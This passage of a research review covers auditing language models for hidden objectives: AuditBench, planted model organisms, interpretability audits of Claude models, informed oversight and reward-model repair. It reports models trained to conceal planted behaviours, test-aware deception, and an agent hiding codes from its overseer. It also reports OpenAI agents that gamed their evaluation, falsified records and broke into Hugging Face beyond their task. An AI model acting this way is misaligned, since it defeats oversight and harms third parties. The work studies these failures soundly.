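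The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The first uses examples of keeping the secret, and the second, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), adds confessions as examples to avoid. They trained one model for each combination, 56 in total.

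The investigator can always chat with the model, and in most tests it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it must make ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. It gets 16 attempts at each model with each tool, for a total of 896 per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
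| Writing the user's side of the chat, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the investigator began, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the audited model's outputs. In each, a second language model writes varied prompts, runs the audited model on them and returns the results. Without this help, the investigator didn't use raw text continuation at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

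Five tools used the audited model's internals. Two of them pushed the activations in a chosen direction. The other three were sparse autoencoders; the *logit lens*, which converts activations partway through the network into the words they make most likely; and *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The usefulness of all five depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model.

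| Behaviour planted with | Concealment trained with | Average effect of the five internal tools on success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Examples of keeping the secret | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples of keeping the secret | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

On the last group, the tools' average success rate was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on the first, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

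A tool can make the investigator less successful by changing how it spends its time. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. With Petri's transcripts, it found the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But it found the model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37, down from 60 with chat alone.

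### Why internals helped less in AuditBench

In the 2025 game, the features were valuable because they led to training documents that explained the hidden objective. AuditBench's investigator had no training data to search, so even an informative feature could only suggest what to ask next. This sometimes helped, as with a model that was trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation and on examples of secrecy. The investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the prompting tools.

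The 2025 game also used an autoencoder trained on the documents about reward-model errors, while AuditBench used a standard one. AuditBench collected its features from 50 general questions, but the strongest result in 2025 came from features that were active while the model was adding chocolate to an omelette. An investigator who sees only features from general questions can't repeat that test.

How much internals help may also depend on what auditors have to find. In AuditBench, they have to identify a model's behaviour, which can be obvious in ordinary conversation if, for example, the model always flatters its users. The 2025 teams saw dozens of odd behaviours early on and had to find a common cause. Internals may be more useful for that task, because activations can link behaviours that have nothing visible in common, but AuditBench doesn't test this.

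The investigator's ability also limits the audit. In one case, the features concerned input and output formats in programming competitions, which is close to the planted behaviour of writing code that just returns the expected test answers. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human researcher or a stronger agent might have made the connection.

It is also possible that internals contributed less in 2025 than they seemed to. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, point out that an internal tool can look useful when it merely helps the auditor obtain what better questions would have revealed. Suppose an auditor already has a transcript D of the model's answers and its own explanation V, and wants to predict its answer Y to a new input X. They prove that adding the output W of an internal tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

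√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the mutual information between the answer and the tool's output, given everything the auditor already has. If the tool adds 0.02 nats (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If it adds nothing new, the gain is zero, however striking its output looks.

To measure how much internal methods add to simply asking a model, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false rule and some had not been trained to explain it. An auditing program was then given ten decisions and predicted others. When models explained their rule truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they gave a false rule or had not been trained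 to explain it, methods based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. The researchers' analysis suggests that gradients track which facts drive the decision, and that the other methods mostly reflect which facts are present in the input.

### How far a planted objective resembles a real one

The large effect of training in AuditBench raises the question of which kind of planted model, if any, resembles a model whose objective arose on its own. Some planted objectives are easy to find. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested one that promotes an imaginary dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The study fitted a sparse autoencoder to the part of the model's activations that features shared with reference models couldn't reconstruct. The top features fired on passages that named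 the mousse. Across three such objectives in two models, suppressing the features found this way reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. This is good causal evidence that the features drive the behaviour, but an objective tied to a named product is much easier for an auditor to recognize than a general tendency to seek high scores.

Two models can also behave alike but differ greatly inside. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, which could compare most of the models with the models they were trained from, and succeeded 41.1% of the time on average. The success rate was 10.8% when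 they mixed the quirk into a model's normal preference training, which is closer to how a quirk might arise in practice, and 16.3% when a new model learned the quirk by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it.

No training method was consistently the easiest or hardest to audit across quirks and base models. People had recommended diluting the training data with unrelated text to make planted models more realistic. Doing so raised the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons and lowered it in two. The models had about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. But if training choices matter this much, a success rate from one set of planted models can't be used to estimate the success rate on a model that nobody tampered with.

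Zhong and colleagues defend planted models by arguing that a method that fails under these favourable conditions will probably fail on harder, real cases. That holds only if the planted models are in fact easier. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a quirk into a model can damage the model in ways that make the quirk harder to read. Zhong and colleagues' models without explanations kept only 86% of the original model's score for general conversation. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO, which restored much of the lost ability, and the logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* study, the correlation between general knowledge and the logit lens's success was 0.76. These are correlations, but they suggest that damage to the models partly explains the logit lens's poor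 results.

A planted objective can therefore be too easy or too hard to find, and it may not be obvious which. But only planted objectives have a known answer, so auditors can use them to refute a claim that a tool always works, or to show that it sometimes does. They are less representative of objectives that emerge from reinforcement learning. The CoinRun agents learned to run right although no document described that goal, and a language model could acquire an objective in the same way. An auditor would then have no text to find, and the model might have no words for its objective. Concealment may also differ, because the models with planted objectives learned secrecy from examples of particular interrogations, whereas a model that hid an objective to protect it might adapt to new interrogations.

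Every model in AuditBench and the 2025 game had a hidden objective or behavior, so their results don't measure how often an audit would wrongly flag a model that has none. An overseer needs to know that false-positive rate before acting on a finding.

### Audits of released models

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues write that methods from the 2025 game informed later audits of production models. Developers describe some of those audits in system cards, which they publish to report a model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with activation oracles, sparse-autoencoder features and attribution graphs (which trace how features affect one another) as practical tools in its alignment assessment.

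Anthropic published another wide-ranging alignment assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. According to an unofficial summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, the company used a sparse autoencoder about two thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to estimate which features had causal effects. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A model may need the concept of manipulation to recognize it in someone else's message, so an active feature justifies a closer look but is far from enough to show that the model has a manipulative objective.

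A finding about Claude Opus 4.7 bears more directly on how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. All Things How, a technology website, reports that when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models. The result suggests some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognizing them. Reading transcripts alone would hardly have revealed such a dependence, because fewer than 1% of those in the main behavioural audit mentioned a test. The increase could also be a side effect, since suppressing activations can disturb more than the concept they seem to represent, as the swaps in the maze network did. According to the website, Anthropic said the finding needed more work and released the model without fully resolving it.

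In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concluded that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Nobody planted an objective in this model, so there is no known answer to check that conclusion against. If an audit finds no hidden objective, the model may not have one, or the tools may have missed it. The success rates in AuditBench make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

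No one appears to have independently confirmed the internal findings. Anthropic did have a draft of the Opus 4.7 alignment section reviewed, but by its own model, Mythos Preview. The review noted that the assessment was done under time pressure and that questions about test awareness remained open. As with proprietary reward models, outsiders can't repeat the measurements without access to the weights or activations.

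## Deciding whether to intervene

An overseer whose inspection flags an agent still has to decide whether to stop it. If bad objectives are rare, most flagged agents may be sound. The decision depends on how rare bad objectives are, how often the inspection raises a false alarm, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The auditing game and AuditBench didn't measure false alarms, so the numbers in the calculation below are invented.

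### What an inspection adds to good behaviour

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 trained agents, 200 (2%) have a bad objective. The overseer first runs behavioural tests on all of them. Every sound agent passes, but so do 180 of the bad ones, because the tests include no situation in which their objectives would make them act differently. Of the 9,980 agents that pass, 1.8% have a bad objective, so the overseer learns very little from a pass.

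The overseer then inspects the insides of the agents that passed. The inspection catches 80% of the bad objectives and wrongly flags 5% of the sound agents.

| | Bad | Sound | Share that are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the tests | 180 | 9,800 | 1.8% |
| Inspection flags them | 144 | 490 | 22.7% |
| Inspection doesn't flag them | 36 | 9,310 | 0.4% |

More than three quarters of the flagged agents are sound, but stopping them all may still be right. Suppose that stopping an agent does 1 unit of harm, through delay and retraining, and that a bad outcome does 20. If p is the probability that an agent's objective is bad, letting it run does 20p units of harm on average, so the overseer should stop it when p is above 5%.

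Without the inspection, p is 1.8% and the overseer lets every agent run, losing an average of 0.36 per agent. With the inspection, the overseer loses 634 by stopping the 634 flagged agents and 36 × 20 = 720 from the bad agents the inspection missed, for a total of 1,354, or 0.14 per agent.

The whole gain comes from decisions that the inspection changed. If the false-alarm rate rose to about 28%, the inspection would flag about 2,736 sound agents along with the 144 bad ones, and a flagged agent would have a 5% chance of being bad. Above that rate, the overseer would let flagged agents run too, so the inspection would change no decisions and the loss would return to 0.36.

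With higher stakes, the inspection becomes useful for clearing agents. If a bad outcome means a loss of 100, the threshold is 1%, and an overseer with only the behavioural tests would stop every agent, losing 1 each time. The inspection lets the overseer run the unflagged agents, which reduces the average loss to 0.42. But once the loss from a bad outcome exceeds about 260, even the 0.4% risk among unflagged agents is too high, and the overseer should stop every agent whatever the inspection finds. When the possible outcome is catastrophic, the bad objectives that an inspection misses therefore matter more than its false alarms.

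### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the two tests err independently, so that a bad agent that passes the behavioural tests is no harder to catch by inspection than any other bad agent. If the 80% held for all 200 bad agents, this assumption would hardly matter, since the inspection would have to catch at least 140 of the 180 that passed. But researchers can only measure that rate on agents they already know are bad, usually because they trained them to be. An agent that behaves well because it recognizes tests might also be much harder to read. If the inspection caught only 20% of the 180, the average loss would be 0.34, barely better than with no inspection. If it caught less than about 14%, a flag would no longer justify stopping an agent.

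The calculation also assumes that stopping works. If stopping prevents the bad outcome only half the time, it is justified only when p is above 10%. After a flag, p is still above that threshold, but stopping wouldn't be justified if it worked less than about 22% of the time. Stopping may also become less likely to work while an overseer waits for more evidence, because an agent that is closer to its target may be harder to stop.

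A second inspection could settle many cases with little extra work. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, an agent that both inspections flagged would have an 82% chance of being bad. But two probes trained on the same activations would probably share many errors.

### Knowing the aim but not the effects

Even a perfect inspection would only show the overseer what outcome the agent is pursuing. In Colognese's model of oversight, the overseer must then judge whether that outcome is acceptable, and a short description may not be enough for that. The agent may know things about its actions that the overseer doesn't, even when its objective sounds as acceptable as "keep the network free of attacks".

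Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, calls this the problem of *informed oversight*, in which the overseer has to find out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. He gives the example of an agent that defends a computer system and earns a high reward when it looks as though nobody attacked. If the agent proposes a change to the system's settings, the overseer can inspect the entire change and still not know whether it keeps intruders out or stops the alarm from detecting them. The agent may know, because training rewarded it for learning what such changes do. An agent told to acquire resources raises the same problem if it can convince its owner that he has resources he doesn't have.

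The overseer needs only the facts the agent knows that bear on the action, and finding them doesn't require reverse-engineering the whole agent. Reading the objective won't supply these facts, because either kind of change would satisfy the objective of keeping the alarm quiet.

Christiano argues that an overseer that refuses to approve any action it doesn't understand would lose much of what makes a capable agent useful. An AI system might propose a design for a particle accelerator and support it with an argument that no physicist can follow. Refusing is safe but gives up the accelerator, and developers who refuse less often will have more capable products. The overseer could ask for an explanation, but training that rewards approval rewards a persuasive false explanation as well as a true one.

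Overseers have reason to ask more of an agent than of a person, even though people also make decisions with effects they didn't foresee. A person who understands why a plan works will overlook a bad effect only by accident. But a training process that tries many actions and keeps those the overseer likes will tend to find actions that look better than they are, just as best-of-N sampling finds the responses that a reward model overrates.

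This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Training might strengthen some line of thought only because it happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement, and a search for a deceptive objective would then find nothing. One proposal is to save copies of the agent throughout training and search backwards for the last acceptable one. That works only if training changes the agent gradually and the overseer can judge the early copies reliably.

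Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes an experiment meant to produce the problem on a small scale. An agent has to remove a sensitive fact from some data, such as whether each person in a set of face photographs is over 60, while altering the data as little as possible. The overseer gets the altered photographs and the right answers for half of them, and tries to predict the rest. The agent gets more reward when the overseer predicts badly. It also gets more reward if its own network can still recover the fact, so it has a reason to hide a code in the photographs that only it can read.

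The agent's decoding network would make an ideal explanation, because the overseer could run it and see exactly what the overseer had missed. Saunders lets the agent choose how much random noise to add to the copy it hands over, and the amount of noise measures the agent's honesty. He expected the agent to find codes that the overseer couldn't read, but the proposal has no results. Everyone knows the agent's objective exactly, but the overseer may still be unable to tell from the photographs whether the agent has achieved it.

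### Correcting for what evaluators believed

An overseer also needs a standard for judging a target outcome. A standard that came from human feedback may contain the evaluators' mistakes about what they saw. In a 2017 simulation, people rated videos of a robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had succeeded and rated it well. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such a rating as a judgment of the behaviour the evaluator believed she saw. They also cite experiments in which language models led people with limited time or skill to overrate answers and computer programs.

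Their theory describes each run by a list of features. If λᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and Rᵢ is how much the evaluator values it, the return she intends for the run is

G = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

She doesn't observe λ. From the video she forms beliefs εᵢ about how strongly each feature is present, and her feedback is

F = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

Suppose an evaluator scores videos of a robot hand on two features, whether it grasps a ball and whether it scratches the table. In the first video, the hand is only in front of the ball, but she believes it has grasped the ball without scratching the table, and gives 10 points. Ordinary training would reward the agent for holding its hand in front of the ball. Someone who knows what she believed can conclude that a grasp is worth 10 and that this run deserves 0. In a second video, she believes she sees both a grasp and a scratch and gives 6 points,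 so a scratch must be worth −4. A run in which the hand scratches the table and misses the ball therefore has a return of −4, even though she never believed she was watching such a run.

If the camera never shows the table, the evaluator always believes it is intact, so her feedback fits every value for scratches equally well. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the intended return of every run if each combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believes she sees, though the values of individual features may remain unknown. For example, if a grasp always scratches the table, feedback on the grasp and scratch together is enough, because nobody needs to know the value of a scratch alone.

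The proof requires a full model of how the evaluator turns videos into beliefs, and a way to compute each run's true features. The second requirement is close to informed oversight, since someone must know that the hand missed the ball before giving that run 0. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has even a complete list of the features people use. They prove that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every return and every feedback pattern that the exact one allows, and if it meets the same condition. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

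### An aim that investigators inferred afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified flaw to get past a program's security and return a string of text as proof. Early accounts described the aim as getting answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's explanation at the time that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the aim more loosely as access to information needed to complete an evaluation.

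Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorized message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

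The best evidence is that the agents didn't need to steal the strings. Within hours of setting up the message board, they could generate the right string for any task. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary under the same title, puts the time at four hours. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who got the string without using the specified flaw. For many tasks, that flaw couldn't work. ExploitGym's developers estimate this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. Agents with those tasks needed a way to make a false success look real, and information about the scorer might have given them one.

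The agents wrongly believed that the scorer checked transcripts. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their strings on the first day and passed. Someone who knew that the agents were trying to get a passing score, but didn't know about this belief, would have expected them to submit the strings that day and stop.

The investigators also looked at the reasons agents wrote down. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 showed both interests. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or transcripts were for about 30%. These categories are hard to separate, because another agent's transcript might also have revealed how the scorer worked. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something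 useful.

An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned those motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work closely. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, although every case found was a small test.

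They also couldn't experiment on the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype, and the company had shut it down after the incident. The maze researchers had been able to move the cheese and see where the mouse went. A comparable test here would have been to tell new agents that nobody would check their transcripts and see whether they lost interest in the scorer. Without such a test, the inference depends on what the agents wrote and did during one week.

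For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that nobody should call such a report independent. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An overseer would need those answers to estimate the risk from the next model.

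The agents' target, a passing score, was harmless in itself and close to what OpenAI had asked for. An overseer who judged only the target would have let them continue. The harm came from how the agents pursued it, and they often wrote that the attack was outside their task. A scan of all the transcripts found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

The aim was also visible before the attack. Wijk and colleagues believe that attempts to fool the evaluation made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began on 11 July. An overseer reading those messages couldn't have predicted that Hugging Face would be the target, but would have had more than a day to stop agents that were plainly working against their own evaluation. Reading that much text is expensive, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing.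 It may also become less reliable. METR argued in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

Either account of the agents' aim would have justified stopping them, but the right repair depends on which account is correct. Better protection for the answers would have made little difference to agents that could already generate them.

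## Explaining and correcting the objective

An overseer who wants to correct a learned reward function needs a standard from people. They know what they want but not which behavior the function rewards, so someone has to explain the function to them. If they misunderstand the explanation, they may leave the fault alone or change something that was right.

### Whether people understand an explained reward

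Suppose a delivery robot's reward is 10 for each parcel it delivers, −2 for each metre it drives on wet floor, and −5 each time it passes close to a person. The most direct way to explain this reward is to list the three numbers. The robot could instead show some of the routes it prefers, or its makers could group wet floors and people as "hazards".

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared a broad range of such explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They varied the number of features in the reward and tested participants' understanding of it in several ways. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire filled in after a task. When the reward had more features, participants had a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Direct information about the reward was effective at every level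 of complexity, but workload rose when participants received all or nearly all of it. Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than any other type of explanation except direct information. When the reward was complex, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

People had designed those groups by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated groups automatically by maximizing

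I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z).

X is the features, Y is the reward, Z is the group that a feature falls into, and I is mutual information. The first term favours groups that predict the reward. The second penalizes groups that take many bits to describe, and β sets the size of the penalty. For example, four equally common types of ground might be worth 0, 1, 9 and 10 points. A person who knows only which group a type is in guesses the group's average.

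| Groups | Complexity | Average error of the guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each type on its own | 2 bits | 0 |
| 0 with 1, and 9 with 10 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 0 with 9, and 1 with 10 | 1 bit | 4.5 |
| All four together | 0 bits | 4.5 |

The third explanation takes as much effort to remember as the second, but people who have it guess no better than people with no explanation.

Sanneman and colleagues tested people in two settings, navigating a grid and collecting samples of different colours. In both, participants reported more workload when the explanation was more complex, and they understood the reward's features less well when the explanation had a larger error. An overseer most needs to predict the behaviour that the reward favours, but participants' understanding of that behaviour was related to the error only in the grid setting. The colour task used more complicated pictures, and the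 researchers suspect that how an abstraction is drawn matters.

Like a learned reward, an explanation can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about the one rare state that an agent will seek out.

An earlier study suggests that one kind of explanation may not be enough. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 non-experts on an agent that played a simple strategy game. They compared saliency maps with bars that split the agent's predicted reward into types. Only participants who saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group did. With roughly 31 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from either explanation alone.

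People can also work out an objective by watching the robot, if it chooses informative behaviours to show. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate Their Objectives* (2019), Sandy Huang and colleagues selected behaviours that help people form a mental model of the robot's objective. A viewer learns nothing about the delivery robot's penalties by watching it in a dry, empty corridor. If it crosses two metres of wet floor to avoid a person but won't cross three, the viewer can infer that its penalty for passing a person is equal to its penalty for crossing between two and three metres of wet floor. That inference assumes that the robot plans well and that the viewer notices it was choosing between passing the person and crossing the wet floor.

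### Asking for the missing demonstrations

People who notice that a reward is missing something still have to supply it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't mind how close it gets to the laptop or was too busy to control the distance.

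In their model, each feature i has a value vᵢ to the demonstrator, and she controls it with a level of care cᵢ. The probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(c₁v₁φ₁(τ) + c₂v₂φ₂(τ) + …),

where φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i in the demonstration. Only the product of care and value appears in the formula. A person who values distance from the laptop at 5 but gives it no care produces the same demonstrations as a careful person who values it at 0.

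Merker and colleagues use variance to look for neglected features, because a feature that someone controls carefully changes little between demonstrations. Suppose the arm passes the laptop at 10, 25, 40 and 55 cm in four demonstrations, which gives a variance of 375. To interpret this number, the program simulates some demonstrators who control the distance and others who ignore it. If a variance near 375 is eight times as likely among those who ignore the distance, and both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability of neglect is 8/9, or about 89%. The program compares every possible set of neglected features in this way. Four features give 16 sets and eight give 256, so a language model first removes features that few people would care about in the task.

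The robot then names the neglected feature in a sentence and asks for new demonstrations. When learning, it assumes that the person took great care over the named feature and little over the rest in the new demonstrations, and did the opposite in the original ones.

In simulations with ten original demonstrations and up to five new ones, the robot recovered the reward better with these requests than with requests about randomly chosen features. The advantage varied when the demonstrator had neglected two features. Neglecting a feature was not always harmful. When the simulated demonstrator ignored the arm's height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because movements that satisfied the other aims tended to stay low anyway.

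Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by moving it with their hands. In one condition the robot only asked for demonstrations, in another it first carried out the movement it had learned, and in the third it named the neglected feature. After three demonstrations, the researchers learned a new reward and used the true reward to measure, on a normalized scale, how much the robot's chosen movements had improved. On average, they improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened by 0.016 when it carried out its learned movement and by 0.018 when it only asked for demonstrations.

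Most of that advantage seems to come from the weighting. When Merker and colleagues gave all the demonstrations in the explanation condition equal weight, the change fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. But that weighting is justified only if the robot has directed the person's attention, since otherwise it can't tell which feature the person will concentrate on.

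The explanation changed how people taught. Most reported emphasizing the named feature, and they controlled the other features less tightly. An ordinary learner could wrongly infer that people didn't care about those other features, which may be why the unweighted result was so poor. People who had watched the robot often misidentified the neglected feature. Even so, five of the twelve preferred watching, five preferred the explanation and two preferred no guidance. Workload didn't differ significantly.

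The researchers had chosen the feature in advance, so the explanation was always right, and the experiment with people didn't test what happens when the detection method is wrong. If a robot named the wrong feature, it would give that feature high weight in demonstrations that contained nothing new about it and discount what they showed about the feature it had missed. The participants also knew all four aims of the task and heard them again before each condition. None had a reason to be indifferent to the laptop, so the study shows how to correct neglect but not how to tell it from indifference. Merker and colleagues suggest a robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

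### Removing a direction from a reward model

Developers with access to a language reward model's weights can change how it computes the score, since the model has no list of features for a person to correct. *Null-space projection* finds a direction in the model's activations associated with an unwanted feature, such as length, and removes that direction before the final step.

Take an invented model with two activations, h, and a head w = (2, 1), so that the score is w · h. A short answer has activations (1, 1) and a padded version of it has (4, 5). They score 3 and 13. The difference between the two is (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction p = (0.6, 0.8). In practice, developers average this difference over many examples. The repair replaces h with

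h′ = h − (p · h)p.

p · h is 1.4 for the short answer and 6.4 for the padded one. After the repair, both answers are at (0.16, −0.12) and score 0.2, so padding no longer raises the score. The repair also changes how a short correct answer at (3, 1) ranks against a long wrong one at (3, 3). The wrong answer

 scored higher before the repair, 9 to 7, but the correct one scores higher after it, 1.8 to 0.6.

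The projection removes everything along p, whatever caused it. If better reasoning also moved the activations by (3, 4), the repaired model would stop rewarding better reasoning.

Fein and colleagues applied this repair to the biases they had measured in five reward models. For length bias, they used school maths problems and checked how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, both when the correct answer was short and when it was padded.

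| Reward model | Short correct answer, before and after repair | Padded correct answer, before and after repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa, an older model | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

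The older model, DeBERTa, rewarded padding, while the four newer ones penalized it so heavily that they often scored a wrong answer above a padded correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues argue that such efforts can create the opposite bias. The repair narrowed the gap in every model, although the improvement for Skywork-V2-8B wasn't statistically significant. Without the bias, DeBERTa judged these problems no better than chance, because its earlier score of 83.7% had come from the padding.

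The repair worked well on hedging. When a correct answer began by admitting some uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the projection, the change for each model was between a loss of 1.8 points and a gain of 3.6. The repair also greatly reduced DeBERTa's position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list, but it changed little in Skywork-V2-8B's multiple-choice results.

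How much of a direction to remove depends on the model. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer high stated confidence when an answer is right and low stated confidence when it is wrong. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-V2-8B. In the second model, those directions apparently carried useful information about whether the answer was right.

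Two biases persisted. The first was a tendency to agree with the user. Even on questions the models could answer correctly on their own, they sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. The projection couldn't reduce this without doing other damage. On one benchmark, it cut Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut agreement with correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8% on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. The second bias was a weak preference for the writing styles of particular language models, which no single direction captured.

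General accuracy barely changed. Across the five models, the average score on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after a combined repair for length, position, uncertainty and confidence. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%. Fein and colleagues report that the repaired models were statistically no worse, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

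### Editing the head

Because the score is a simple product, developers can remove the direction from the head instead of from every set of activations:

w′ = w − α(w · p)p.

In the example, α = 1 gives w′ = (0.8, −0.6), which produces the same repaired scores as before. An α of 0.5 would halve the reward for moving along p, and an α of 2 would turn it into an equally large penalty.

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used this kind of edit on eight reward models. They built a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one. For the professional part, two lawyers drafted or revised questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, then rewrote each answer at about the same length with one flaw, such as invented authority or a missing caveat.

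For each reward model, the researchers chose the three or four kinds of professional flaw that it handled worst. They collected training pairs in which the model preferred the flawed response and averaged the difference in activations to get one direction for each kind of flaw. Then they removed the part of the head that lay along any of these directions. For comparison, they retrained the original models on the same kind of pairs mixed with ordinary preference data. These are averages over the eight models, with the better of two retraining mixtures:

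| Test | Original | Retrained | Edited head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted flaws | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Other flaws | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard questions | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

The average gain on the targeted flaws is 24.0 points, although the paper's summary gives 21.1. Retraining did slightly better on untargeted flaws.

Some losses don't show in the averages. In GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the edit raised accuracy on hard chat questions from 31.8% to 64.3% but lowered it on hard maths questions from 36.2% to 28.9%. The strength that worked best was above 1 for every model, ranging from 1.1 to 2.5. At 2.5, the edited head penalizes the removed directions 1.5 times as heavily as it used to reward them. This could create the opposite bias, as a correction for length bias did.

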